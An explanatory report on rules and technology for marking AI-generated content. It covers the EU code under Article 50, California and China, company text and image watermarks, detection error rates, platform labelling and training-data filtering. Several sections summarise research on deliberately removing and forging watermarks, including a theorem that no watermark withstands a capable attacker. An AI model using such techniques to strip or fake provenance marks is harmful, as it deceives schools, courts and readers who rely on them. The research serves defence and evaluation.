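The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* details the marking techniques that Article 50 doesn't name. Six independent experts drafted it with input from more than 187 participants. The Commission published it on June 10, 2026, and later judged it adequate, as did the AI Board, which represents the member states. Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance, but the Commission says that if a company doesn't sign, different national authorities will assess its methods case by case.

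For images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs and Word documents, signatories add both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, so that one mark may survive if the other is lost. A company can use a single technique if it proves that this works at least as well as the two together. It can also keep fingerprints or logs of its outputs, but these are not enough on their own.

Chat replies and text on web pages, which the code calls free-form text, need only a watermark, because the code's drafters concluded that such text can't carry metadata. Text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, needs no mark. The drafters chose that length because current methods can mark a 200-token text with at least basic reliability, and they expect the threshold to fall. For now, the threshold exempts a lot of text that people might want to check, since fake product reviews and scam messages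 are often shorter than 150 words.

Signatories also agree to preserve marks. If a user uploads an image with signed metadata, the system should keep it where it can. The provider's terms must forbid customers from deliberately removing metadata marks, although for open-source systems a note in the documentation is enough. Signatories may not sell or promote tools for getting round the marks.

### Free detectors, with an exception for text

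People need a detector to read a machine-readable mark, so each signatory must provide one free of charge. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the detector is expensive to run. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups always get free, unlimited checks.

If the general public may see a system's output, the public must normally be able to use the detector. However, a company may restrict the detector for watermarks in free-form text to verified experts with a legitimate need, because a less reliable detector could mislead people, such as a teacher who might treat a weak match as proof of cheating. The restriction is supposed to end when more reliable detectors become the state of the art, but the code sets no date.

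The code also requires a detector to show whether it found metadata, a watermark or something else, and its operator must delete the uploaded content immediately afterwards. Users can ask for a signed record of the result, with the time and a hash of the content, which would help a journalist who later has to defend a story. If a company replaces its detector, the new one must still read the old marks.

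### Four requirements and no pass mark

The code explains what each of Article 50's four requirements means in practice.

| Requirement | What the marks and detectors must achieve | How a signatory shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | People can get a detection result and understand it | An assessment with users |
| Reliable | The detector separates the company's marked outputs from other content, across different lengths and subjects | Error rates on varied samples |
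| Robust | The mark survives compression, cropping, screenshots and paraphrasing, and resists deliberate removal or copying | The same error rates after such changes |
| Interoperable | People can check content without knowing which company's model made it | A common standard for metadata now, and a shared solution for watermarks by February 2, 2027 |

None of these comes with a minimum score. Signatories must demonstrate "low error rates", but they choose the test samples and report results on their own benchmarks until the field has recognised benchmarks. They are also assessed on all their marks together, so good metadata can make up for a weak watermark on an image. A chat reply has only the watermark.

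There is a reasonable case for leaving out numbers. A Commission study from May 2026 found existing text-marking techniques "promising" but still in need of work, and a fixed score might soon be too easy to meet or might require something that nobody can yet do. But without them, nobody can say in advance how weak a mark has to be before it breaks the law. An authority will find it much easier to prove that a company has added no mark than that its mark is inadequate.

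The interoperability deadline addresses the problem that an editor who suspects an article is AI-generated doesn't know whether to try Anthropic's detector, Google's or OpenAI's. Trying them all takes time and increases the risk of a false alarm. If ten detectors each have a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly flags a human-written article is 1 − 0.99^10, or almost 10%.

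Signatories can solve this by agreeing on a common method for sending a query to the right detector, building a shared detector that any signatory can join, or putting a public "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use. A signpost would avoid most of the extra false alarms, because the editor would run only one detector. The solution they choose must not weaken the watermark.

### Enforcement and the first days of full application

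National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 50 in most cases, but the Commission's AI Office generally supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. These systems should include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A small company that builds an image app on someone else's model will usually answer to a national authority.

Member states were supposed to name those national authorities by August 2, 2025, but many missed the deadline. The Digital Omnibus acknowledges in its opening recitals that delays in setting up national governance had made compliance harder than expected. That passage is mainly about high-risk AI systems, but many of the same authorities must also enforce the marking rules.

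When the last grace period ended on December 2, 2026, the most visible problem was detection. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that large technology companies were struggling to let people check whether a text came from their tools. Scott Aaronson, who proposed OpenAI's unreleased watermark in 2022, told Byrne he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. A company without a public text detector isn't necessarily breaking the law, since the code allows companies to restrict access, but giving no access to schools or journalists would be harder to defend.

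### California and China

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the law's start from January 1 to August 2, 2026, the same day as the EU's. The Act applies to providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in the state. They must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label and provide a free public detector. The Act does not cover text, and marking text has caused most of the argument in Europe.

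California's law asks for more detail than the EU code for the media that both cover. The hidden disclosure should include the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, as far as feasible and reasonable. The EU code only encourages most of this. California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

AB 853 also set duties for other companies. From January 1, 2027, social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users must check for provenance data that follows a recognised standard, show users what it reveals and not knowingly remove it. From the same date, sites that offer model weights or source code for download may not knowingly host a generative system that does not add the required disclosures. This could affect open-weight models, which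 Europe's law reaches less directly. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users attach a signed record to real photographs.

China's labelling measures took effect on September 1, 2025, almost a year before the European and Californian rules. They apply to text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Services must put a visible or audible label on content that could confuse or mislead the public, and a hidden one in the metadata of every generated file. The government encourages watermarks but does not require them. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but must then accept responsibility for labelling it. The service must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

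Chinese platforms have to check files when users post them. If a file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform tells viewers so. If the metadata doesn't, but the user declares that the content is AI-generated, the label says that it may be. If there is neither, but the platform finds other traces of AI generation, it labels the content as suspected of being AI-generated. These labels give viewers some idea of how strong the evidence is, but a platform can also publicly label a genuine photograph as suspected.

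| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2, 2026; December 2 for older systems | August 2, 2026; platforms from January 1, 2027 | September 1, 2025 |
| Text | Yes, with a 200-token minimum in the code | No | Yes |
| Hidden mark | Metadata and watermark for most media; watermark for free-form text | Disclosure in images, video and audio | Metadata; watermarks encouraged |
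| Visible label | Deployers label deepfakes and some published text | Provider offers users the option | Required for content that could mislead |
| Platforms | Code encourages them to keep metadata | Must detect, show and preserve provenance data | Must check metadata and label content |

The duties on platforms make the biggest difference to ordinary viewers, because few of them will ever upload a picture to a detector. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge argued that providers will have to work with platforms to make the marks visible. Pasquarelli also pointed to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. If so, platforms that earn money from engagement have a reason to show as few labels as the law allows.

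### Who signed and what they built

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026. The European Commission counted 266 signatories by November 18. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 had signed the section for deployers. About half of the July signatories were small or recent companies. The list also includes the European Court of Auditors and the National Bank of Romania.

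Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the provider section. Meta had refused to sign the EU's separate code on general-purpose models. The November list of providers doesn't include xAI, the image company Midjourney or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. These companies still have to comply with Article 50 if it covers their systems, and they may mark their outputs even though they aren't on the list.

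**Google** had the least to change. It already used SynthID on most of its AI-generated text, images, audio and video, according to Information Age.

**Anthropic** had no text watermark before the law. It announced in August that new Claude models would mark their text worldwide, and it has since added the watermark to older ones. The mark also appears when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. On six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words. According to Anthropic, the text detector is still in private preview, open to the groups that the code lists and to some businesses that need to check their own Claude outputs.

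**OpenAI** began with images. It says images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API have both signed metadata and a SynthID watermark, which anyone can check for on a public page. In July it said it was extending the marks to audio and working on text, but in August its help page still described marking text as a goal.

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* announced a text watermark on October 5. Sharma (2026), in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*, reports that ChatGPT and Codex would start using it in the EU over the following weeks and that API customers anywhere could choose to turn it on. OpenAI gave researchers access to the detector first. The company calls the method textGrain and says it "matched or exceeded" alternatives such as SynthID, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and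 Codex* (2026).

OpenAI's figures give some idea of what companies can offer under a law that sets no minimum standard for detection. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, with a target false positive rate of 1%, the company's detector caught about 80% of unedited 200-token passages, the shortest length the code covers. Detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words had changed.

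Marking only in the EU may also raise a legal question about outputs that are generated elsewhere but used there. Article 50 does not limit its requirement to outputs generated in Europe, and the Act can apply when people in the EU use something that a system produced elsewhere. For example, a New York company could write a press release with unmarked ChatGPT text and send it to readers in Paris. Anthropic avoids this problem by marking everywhere, though it says it does so because it has no durable way to limit the watermark by region.

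### What the law changed

In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a highly accurate text watermark ready to release but had spent about two years arguing over whether to use it. In an OpenAI survey, almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it watermarked text and a rival didn't. OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to help write in a second language.

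The law largely removed the first of these problems in Europe, because OpenAI's main competitors have to mark their text too. The rollout fits this explanation, since OpenAI made the watermark standard in the EU but left it optional for API customers. Within ten weeks of the August deadline, two of the largest AI companies had announced text watermarks that neither had previously offered to the public.

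The law had less effect on images. OpenAI was adding signed metadata to them years before Article 50 applied, and Google developed SynthID without a legal duty to do so. Both companies had other reasons to mark media, such as avoiding blame for convincing fakes. Commercial incentives mostly discouraged marking text, and only a rule that also covered competitors changed the decision.

The law left some unmarked alternatives, since people can still run open-weight models privately. The worry about stigma also remains, because a watermark is equally detectable whether the writer needed help with English or didn't want to write an essay.

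### Does marking make the writing worse?

Anthropic's announcement started a public argument about text quality. The technology blog post *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (Daring Fireball, 2026) argued that a writing tool should not sacrifice "an iota" of clarity or quality to embed hidden clues about where a text came from. Other critics argued more generally that a watermark influences which words the model uses and so, by definition, makes the text worse.

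Two experts who led work on the code rejected this. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics at the University of Sheffield, told Euractiv that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had discussed the 200-token threshold with major providers. Uuk reported that Dino Pedreschi, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa, agreed. Anthropic said its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but its announcement gave no figures.

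The kind of watermark that Anthropic describes does not necessarily harm text. If each word keeps its original probability on average, there is no reason to expect the marked choice to be worse than the unmarked one. The argument that a watermark must harm text by definition is stronger against the green-list method.

Daring Fireball's objection is harder to dismiss because it is partly about what Anthropic promised. Anthropic says on its support page that the watermark "doesn't change the meaning, quality, or readability" of a response. The best public evidence is still Google's trial on live Gemini queries. The trial rules out a large loss of quality, but thumbs-up ratings can't show a slightly worse rhythm in one paragraph, and Google tested its own models, not Claude. In a later article, Anthropic repeats the unqualified claim that watermarking does not affect quality, but also makes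 the narrower claim that there is no "practical impact", which is closer to what the evidence supports. No trial of any size would satisfy a writer who objects in principle to any hidden influence on word choice.

Some users worry more about what a mark implies than about how the text reads. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that press officers who use Claude to clean up, translate or format a release they wrote themselves could end up with an AI mark on it. The risk is greatest with translations, because Claude chooses every word.

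Article 50 may not require a mark on edited or translated text. Standard editing is exempt, and a faithful translation arguably leaves the meaning of the original unchanged. But Anthropic applies the watermark at the model level, to all the text the model generates, so a press officer's edit or translation can carry a mark that the law doesn't require. To use the exemption, the company would need a reliable way to tell editing from writing while the model is generating text, and users would have an obvious reason to describe a request for a new essay as an edit.

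## How reliable marks are for platforms, identity checks and later training runs

A school, bank or social network can use a mark only if it survives what people do to the content after generating it. Marks in pictures usually survive ordinary handling, but marks in text often disappear when someone rewrites or translates the text. Researchers usually report a detector's detection rate (the share of marked items it catches) and its false positive rate (the share of unmarked items it wrongly flags).

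### Text after rewriting and translation

*Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026) compared eleven text watermarks. A small open-weight model wrote passages of 200 tokens, and the researchers set each detector to flag about 1% of unmarked text. They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, paraphrase or translate the marked passages. The table gives detection rates for four of the schemes.

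| Scheme | Untouched | Paraphrased | Translated into German | Translated into French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text (open implementation) | 99.9% | 42.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Green list | 99.9% | 19.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| ATW, the best after paraphrasing | 100% | 64.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| DEW, the best after translation | 99.9% | 54.3% | 52.1% | 29.9% |

Translation almost erases the first three marks because they depend on exact words, which translation replaces. DEW, the researchers' own scheme, gives similar scores to words with similar meanings, so part of the signal remains after translation. But at this strength DEW makes the writing worse. When GPT-4o-mini compared marked and unmarked passages, the unmarked ones won 11 percentage points more often, while for SynthID-Text marked and unmarked passages won about equally often.

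Schäfer and colleagues set their thresholds on unmarked English text, so they don't know how often a paraphrased or translated human text would trigger a false alarm. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) checked this for paraphrasing, with a different watermark. Paraphrasing cut detection of marked text to 35% on one model and 57% on another, and the detector flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased unmarked texts.

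The near-perfect scores for untouched text are probably higher than commercial products would achieve. OpenAI's detector missed about a fifth of unedited passages of the same length. The small model in the laboratory test was continuing web pages, which gave it more freedom in word choice than a stronger model has when answering a specific question.

A watermark's reliability also depends heavily on its settings. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested a version of SynthID-Text from MarkLLM, the same open toolkit that Schäfer and colleagues used, and detected only about 20% of untouched marked texts. The detector returned "uncertain" for most of the others. It also wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked samples, including a standard sentence for typing practice. This is weak evidence about Google's own service, but it shows that a court can conclude very little from a watermark's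 name without the settings and error rates.

Short AI-generated texts are hard to detect by any method. Detection drops significantly below 30 to 50 words, according to Puccetti (2026) in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission. *Synthetic Text Detection in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) found that detectors which look for the general style of AI writing did better than watermarks on short texts, but watermarks held up better when someone swapped individual words.

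### Images and sound after ordinary handling

Google's image watermark has the best published results. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs and 30 common changes such as compression, colour shifts and cropping. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector caught every unaltered watermarked image and 99.98% of the altered ones. It still caught 98% when the researchers combined several changes at their most severe settings. The seven rival watermarks averaged between 66% and 91% across the common changes, and most did worst on changes of shape and position or on combinations of changes.

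Google ran this test on its own product, and other companies' marks can be much more fragile. Vyas and Davis (2026) reported in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images* that Reuters made 40 images with Meta's Muse Image and put them through Meta's preview detector. The detector verified all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. With only 40 images, the true miss rate could be from about 40% to 70%. Meta answered that heavy cropping can destroy the signal. A research watermark in *Where is the Watermark?* (2025) did better, remaining detectable in 76% to 91% of images after half the picture was removed, at a false positive rate of about 1%.

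AI editing damages marks more than cropping or compression does, because the editing model redraws the picture. *Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (2026) reports that detectors found the mark in at most 42.6% of images after an ordinary AI edit and one further distortion, such as compression. A new editing method designed to preserve marks kept two of the three tested watermarks detectable in at least 97.8% of images under most distortions, but editing companies would have to choose to use it.

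In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), detectors caught 97% to 100% of marked audio recordings after MP3 or AAC compression. Detection was far less predictable with neural codecs, which compress a recording into a short code and use a neural network to rebuild the sound.

| Compression | DeltaMark | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 or AAC | 100% | 100% | 97% to 100% |
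| DAC (neural codec, three settings) | 97% to 99.5% | 55% to 91% | 0% |
| TiCodec (neural codec) | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Neural codecs are now common in both compression and speech generation, according to *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026), so a cloned voice could lose its mark on the way to the listener without anyone trying to remove it. Changing the speed of a recording is also difficult for every method that *NeuMark* (2026) compared, because the detector can no longer locate each part of the signal.

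### Deliberate removal and forgery

Signed metadata is the easiest mark to remove, and many websites delete it automatically. Watermarks vary more in how well they survive changes to an image. In *Are Watermarked Images Editable?*, after an AI model regenerated marked pictures, one watermark was still detectable in about 95% of them and another in only 26%.

People can also forge marks by adding a provider's mark to content that its model never produced. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, forged and removed several text watermarks with an average success rate of over 80%, for less than $50. A forged mark could make an honest student look like a cheat, or make a genuine document look fake.

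Puccetti found that strengthening protection against one of these attacks tends to weaken protection against the other. A watermark that survives heavy editing also survives an edit that reverses the meaning of a sentence, so the provider's mark remains on a statement its model never generated. Adding a digital signature doesn't fully solve the problem, since a forger can delete the signature and then edit the watermarked text.

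### The limit on every watermark

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that no watermark can withstand every capable attacker if two assumptions hold. The first is that the attacker can judge whether a changed output answers the request as well as the original did. The second is that the attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality and eventually lead to a wide range of other good answers. The attacker doesn't need the secret key, or even to know which watermark the provider uses.

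The proof works because most good answers to a request carry no mark. If the detector rarely flags unmarked text, only a small fraction of good answers can be marked, so an attacker who can move freely among good answers will eventually reach an unmarked one. The new answer can differ in meaning from the old one, since a student who wants a good grade doesn't care whether the final essay makes the same argument as the first draft.

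Zhang and colleagues also removed three existing text watermarks in practice. The average green-list score fell from 6.2 standard deviations to 1.6, below the usual threshold of 4, and GPT-4 rated the new texts only slightly worse.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, dispute that the assumptions hold in practice. They ran several versions of the attack on 270 marked texts and removed the mark 26% of the time on average. When people checked whether the texts had kept their quality, the success rate fell to about 10%. Even after hundreds of changes, other models could always match a text to its original, so the attack did not move freely among good answers. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% against human opinions.

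Their results show that removal was harder in 2025 than the theorem suggests, but they don't refute it, because the theorem is about attackers who meet its conditions. The experiments used models such as GPT-4o as judges, which are now well behind the frontier. Zhang and colleagues expected both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improved, so the 10% figure may already be out of date. Anyone with an unmarked model of similar quality can also avoid a watermark much more simply, by having that model write the answer.

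A mark that an expert could remove can still be useful, because most people never try to remove it. Someone who pastes a chatbot's answer straight into a product review leaves the mark in place, and so does a website operator who publishes thousands of generated articles without reading them. Zhang and colleagues accept that weaker marks can make cheating and misinformation less convenient, and can help developers keep generated text out of training data.

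### Unmarked content is the larger gap

Even a perfect detector finds only marked content. If half of all generated images came from tools that add a mark, and the detector caught 99% of those, it would still miss just over half of the total. *VendorBench-100* (2026) likewise criticises marking schemes for offering no protection against generators that don't take part or unmarked content already in circulation.

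Open-weight models are the hardest to mark reliably. Schäfer and colleagues note that people who run a model on their own computers can typically turn off its text watermark. Puccetti suggests building the mark into the weights of open models instead, though this leaves a weaker signal. Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* that a model can learn to produce marked text by itself. They also showed that further training on ordinary text, which anyone with the weights can do, can make the model stop producing marked text.

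Some providers are also outside the practical reach of European or Californian authorities, particularly small services with no office or assets there. A fraudster can choose one for that reason.

Files made before a company starts adding watermarks remain unmarked, and a better detector cannot change that. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, checked 200 images that people had made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and posted on X in April 2026. None of the 145 images from before April 25 carried a SynthID watermark, while 36 of the 55 from that date onwards did. OpenAI announced the watermark only in May.

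*Dream machine* (2026) reports that Google had marked more than 100 billion items with SynthID by its 2026 developer conference and was extending the system to OpenAI, ElevenLabs and Kakao. An ordinary generated picture is therefore more likely to carry a mark, but the total doesn't measure what share of all generated content, or of harmful generated content, is marked.

### Why detectors without marks cannot fully fill the gap

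Other detectors look for unintended differences between human and machine writing, and their accuracy depends on how large those differences are. Statisticians measure this with the total variation distance (TV), which is 0 when humans and machines produce every text with the same probability and 1 when they never produce the same text. For any set of texts, the probability that a machine's text is in the set exceeds the probability that a human's text is in it by at most TV.

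The texts that a detector flags are one such collection, so:

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

If TV is 0.3, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 31% of machine-written texts. AUROC, a common overall score, averages the detection rate across all possible false positive rates. It equals the chance that the detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived the limit:

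AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With TV = 0.3, this gives 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.045 = 0.755. No detector can beat that score, because the limit depends on how much machine text differs from human text. A watermark avoids this limit by adding a difference that only someone with the key can measure.

TV seems to be large for now, although the bound doesn't determine its size. Epoch AI (2026) tested three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. Two of them flagged none of the 495 human passages, and the third flagged 4%. All three flagged at least 99% of the text that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a plain prompt. By the inequality above, TV must have been close to 1 for these texts.

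But detection got worse when the models imitated a particular author after reading five samples of that person's work. The detectors then missed 10% to 18% of passages, and 24% to 29% of the scientific ones. Epoch AI tested only this simple form of disguise, not paraphrasing tools or manual editing. Its human samples also came from well-known writers, so the low false positive rates may not apply to students. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research that found several detectors were biased against people writing in a second language.

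Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, pointed out that total variation (TV) grows with the amount of text. If one passage gives a TV of 0.3, then 100 independent passages from the same source give at least 0.97. This helps a platform judge whether an account with hundreds of posts is automated, but it is much less help to a teacher with one essay.

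### What an alarm is worth in a school or a court

Suppose 5% of 10,000 texts carry a mark, and the detector catches 80% of marked texts with a false positive rate of 1%. It correctly flags 400 of the 500 marked texts and wrongly flags 95 of the 9,500 unmarked ones. So 95 of the 495 flagged texts, or about 19%, are flagged wrongly, even though the detector is wrong about only 1% of unmarked texts. Small changes to these assumptions would change that share a lot.

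| Share of texts marked | Detection rate | False positive rate | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 81% |
| 5% | 80% | 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 80% | 1% | 45% |
| 5% | 17% | 1% | 47% |
| 5% | 80% | 5.4% | 44% |

The fourth row uses OpenAI's detection rate after a quarter of the words have changed. If every student who used the model edited the text that much, most alarms would be for students who hadn't used it. The last row uses the false positive rate from *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*.

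False alarms also add up. A student who hands in 40 honest assignments, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, has about a 33% chance of at least one if the errors are independent. Even a correct alarm doesn't prove cheating, and Anthropic itself calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive", since a student may have used Claude only for a translation. A school can reasonably respond to an alarm by asking for earlier drafts or talking to the student, but an alarm by itself isn't enough to justify punishment.

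A court usually has one disputed text and some other evidence about it. In the main example, an alarm is 80 times as likely if the text is marked as if it isn't. If the other evidence puts the probability that the text is marked at 50%, an alarm raises it to almost 99%. If the starting probability is only 5%, an alarm raises it to 81%, well short of what a criminal conviction should need. The calculation assumes that nobody forged the mark.

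Ali proposes requiring several detectors to agree, and compares this with the Scottish rule that crucial facts in a criminal case need two independent sources. Ali tested OpenAI's SynthID checker and four detectors that don't need marks, using 200 AI-generated images and 200 real photographs.

| Detectors that had to agree | AI images caught | Real photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 98% | 28% |
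| At least 2 of 5 | 91.5% | 2% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 69% | 0% |

SynthID alone flagged none of the real photographs, but there were only 200, so its true false positive rate could still be as high as 1.8%. Agreement between detectors is also less convincing if they learned from similar data, because they may then make the same mistakes.

### Platforms often lose or hide the marks

Most people will see a mark only if the platform reads it and shows a label. In October 2025, the news outlet Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about a third. TikTok labelled only content made with its own AI tool.

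Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About half |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

These were favourable conditions, since the content came from large companies that had promised to support marking and nobody was trying to hide its origin. Results depended on the tool, the platform and the device used for the upload. Some failures occurred because companies used different places to record that an image was AI-generated. Meta's tool used an older metadata field that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't check, according to IPTC, the standards body that maintains the field. Google and OpenAI used C2PA records. A watermark would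 avoid this problem, but a platform needs access to the right detector to read it.

X removes C2PA metadata. Ali found none on any of the 200 AI-generated images from X, but could still read the watermark on 36 of them. This supports the European code's requirement for two kinds of mark on the same image.

People can also check a file themselves, if the company offers a detector. In August 2026, just after the European and Californian rules took effect, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 large providers of AI tools. Seven seemed to have no dedicated public detector. Among the rest, only one provider's detector correctly identified all the images from that provider's own tool.

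Some platforms have started looking for AI content without relying on marks. Axios reported that Substack has built in Pangram, one of the detectors that Epoch AI tested, and that LinkedIn is testing a button for readers to report what "seems like AI slop". These methods can find unmarked content, but they also produce false positives, which are serious for writers whose income depends on the platform.

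### A missing mark proves nothing in an identity check

A bank that finds an AI mark on a customer's selfie video has good reason to investigate, but it learns almost nothing from the absence of a mark. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applications contain a generated face, and two of those still carry a readable mark because the fraudsters were careless. After the bank rejects those two, 8 of the remaining 998 applications are fraudulent, so the risk has fallen only from 1% to 0.8%.

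A better watermark would hardly change this, because fraudsters can switch to unmarked tools if marked ones get them caught. A bank that treated "no mark found" as a sign of a genuine video would make itself easier to deceive. Gowal and colleagues, who built Google's image watermark, write that the watermark alone will not solve impersonation.

Banks therefore need positive evidence that a video is real, such as a live check with unpredictable instructions or a signed record from a trusted camera. Signed records are becoming more practical for photographs. *Dream machine* reports that most major camera makers supported C2PA by late 2025. But many honest customers have older phones, so a bank can't treat a missing signature as proof of fraud.

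Someone confronted with a real recording in court or by an insurer can claim that AI made it, which legal scholars call the "liar's dividend". The lack of an AI mark doesn't disprove that claim, and a forged mark would appear to support it.

### How labels change what readers believe

DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* notes that labelling rules rest on the assumption that a visible warning will build trust. Experiments suggest that labels make people more doubtful, sometimes without good reason. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested this with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them.

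The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants seemed to assume that AI had written the whole of a labelled article with no human supervision. A newspaper that used AI to tidy an accurate story could therefore lose some readers' trust, while a false story by a human writer would carry no label.

Labelling some content can also change how people judge unlabelled content. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found that when some false headlines carried fact-checkers' warnings, people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate. Readers apparently took the missing warning to mean that someone had checked the story. The experiment did not test AI labels, so the size of the effect may differ. But if the same happens with AI labels, a platform that labels a third of generated videos may make the rest more convincing.

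### Filtering generated text out of training data

Developers who train a model on web pages can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a school, because a wrong flag doesn't accuse anyone. If they delete everything that the detector in the main example flags, the share of marked text falls from 5% to about 1%, and they lose only 1% of the unmarked text. Gowal and colleagues expect companies to run image detectors for this purpose on a very large scale.

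Filtering marked text out of training data is difficult in practice because a developer can usually read its own watermark but not its competitors', and sending billions of pages to other companies' detectors would be slow and expensive. Filtering also misses generated text that never carried a mark or lost it when translated.

How much this matters depends on how much generated text harms later models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a series of small language models, each on text generated by the one before. The models gradually got worse, losing rare material first, a process the researchers call model collapse. Rare material is lost first because a sample can miss it. If a fact appears in one of every 1,000 sentences, a random sample of 1,000 sentences will leave it out about 37% of the time, and a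 model trained only on that sample can't pass the fact on.

Critics object that real developers don't throw away all their human text after each model. Even in the original experiments, keeping 10% of the human data made the decline much smaller. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested both replacing the old data with generated data and adding generated data to it, and found that only replacement led to collapse. In a simple mathematical model, the error grew without limit when data was replaced, but never exceeded about 1.6 times its starting value when data accumulated.

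*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is less reassuring. It shows that, in its mathematical setting, even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can prevent larger training sets from improving a model. The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse, since a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. The quality of the synthetic data also matters. Many developers deliberately train on generated text that they have selected or checked, which is very different from copying unchecked web pages. The evidence supports using marks to control what goes into a training set, but not the prediction that models will inevitably decay without them.

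Marks can also leave a trace in a model trained on marked text. A watermark makes some word sequences slightly more common, and the new model partly learns this pattern. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, tested for this in open-weight models. They could detect training on marked text even when it made up only 5% of the training data, with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of so strong a signal appearing by accident.

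A provider could use this test to investigate whether a competitor had trained a model on its outputs without permission. The trace is weaker when marked text makes up less of the training data or the original watermark is less robust, and it is harder to find without access to the suspect model's weights. The trace also can't show intent, because a developer that collects enough web pages will pick up some marked text by accident.

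## The legal powers to delay or halt a model

Marking outputs shows where they came from but doesn't restrict the model that made them. A government that considers a model too dangerous needs a way to delay or halt it. In June 2026 the US government did this with models from two companies, through a formal order to Anthropic and an informal request to OpenAI, without a statute written for this purpose.

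### What a government can stop

If a government halts training, even the developer never gets the new capability. A ban on internal use stops the developer's staff from using a finished but unreleased model, which matters because they may be using it to build the next one. Blocking a public release leaves the developer and perhaps some partners with access. Withdrawing a model after release also affects everyone who has started to rely on it.

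| What the government stops | What can continue | Legal route |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Use of existing models | FRONTIER Act emergency order (proposed); treaty limits on compute (proposed) |
| Internal use | Work with older models | FRONTIER Act emergency order (proposed) |
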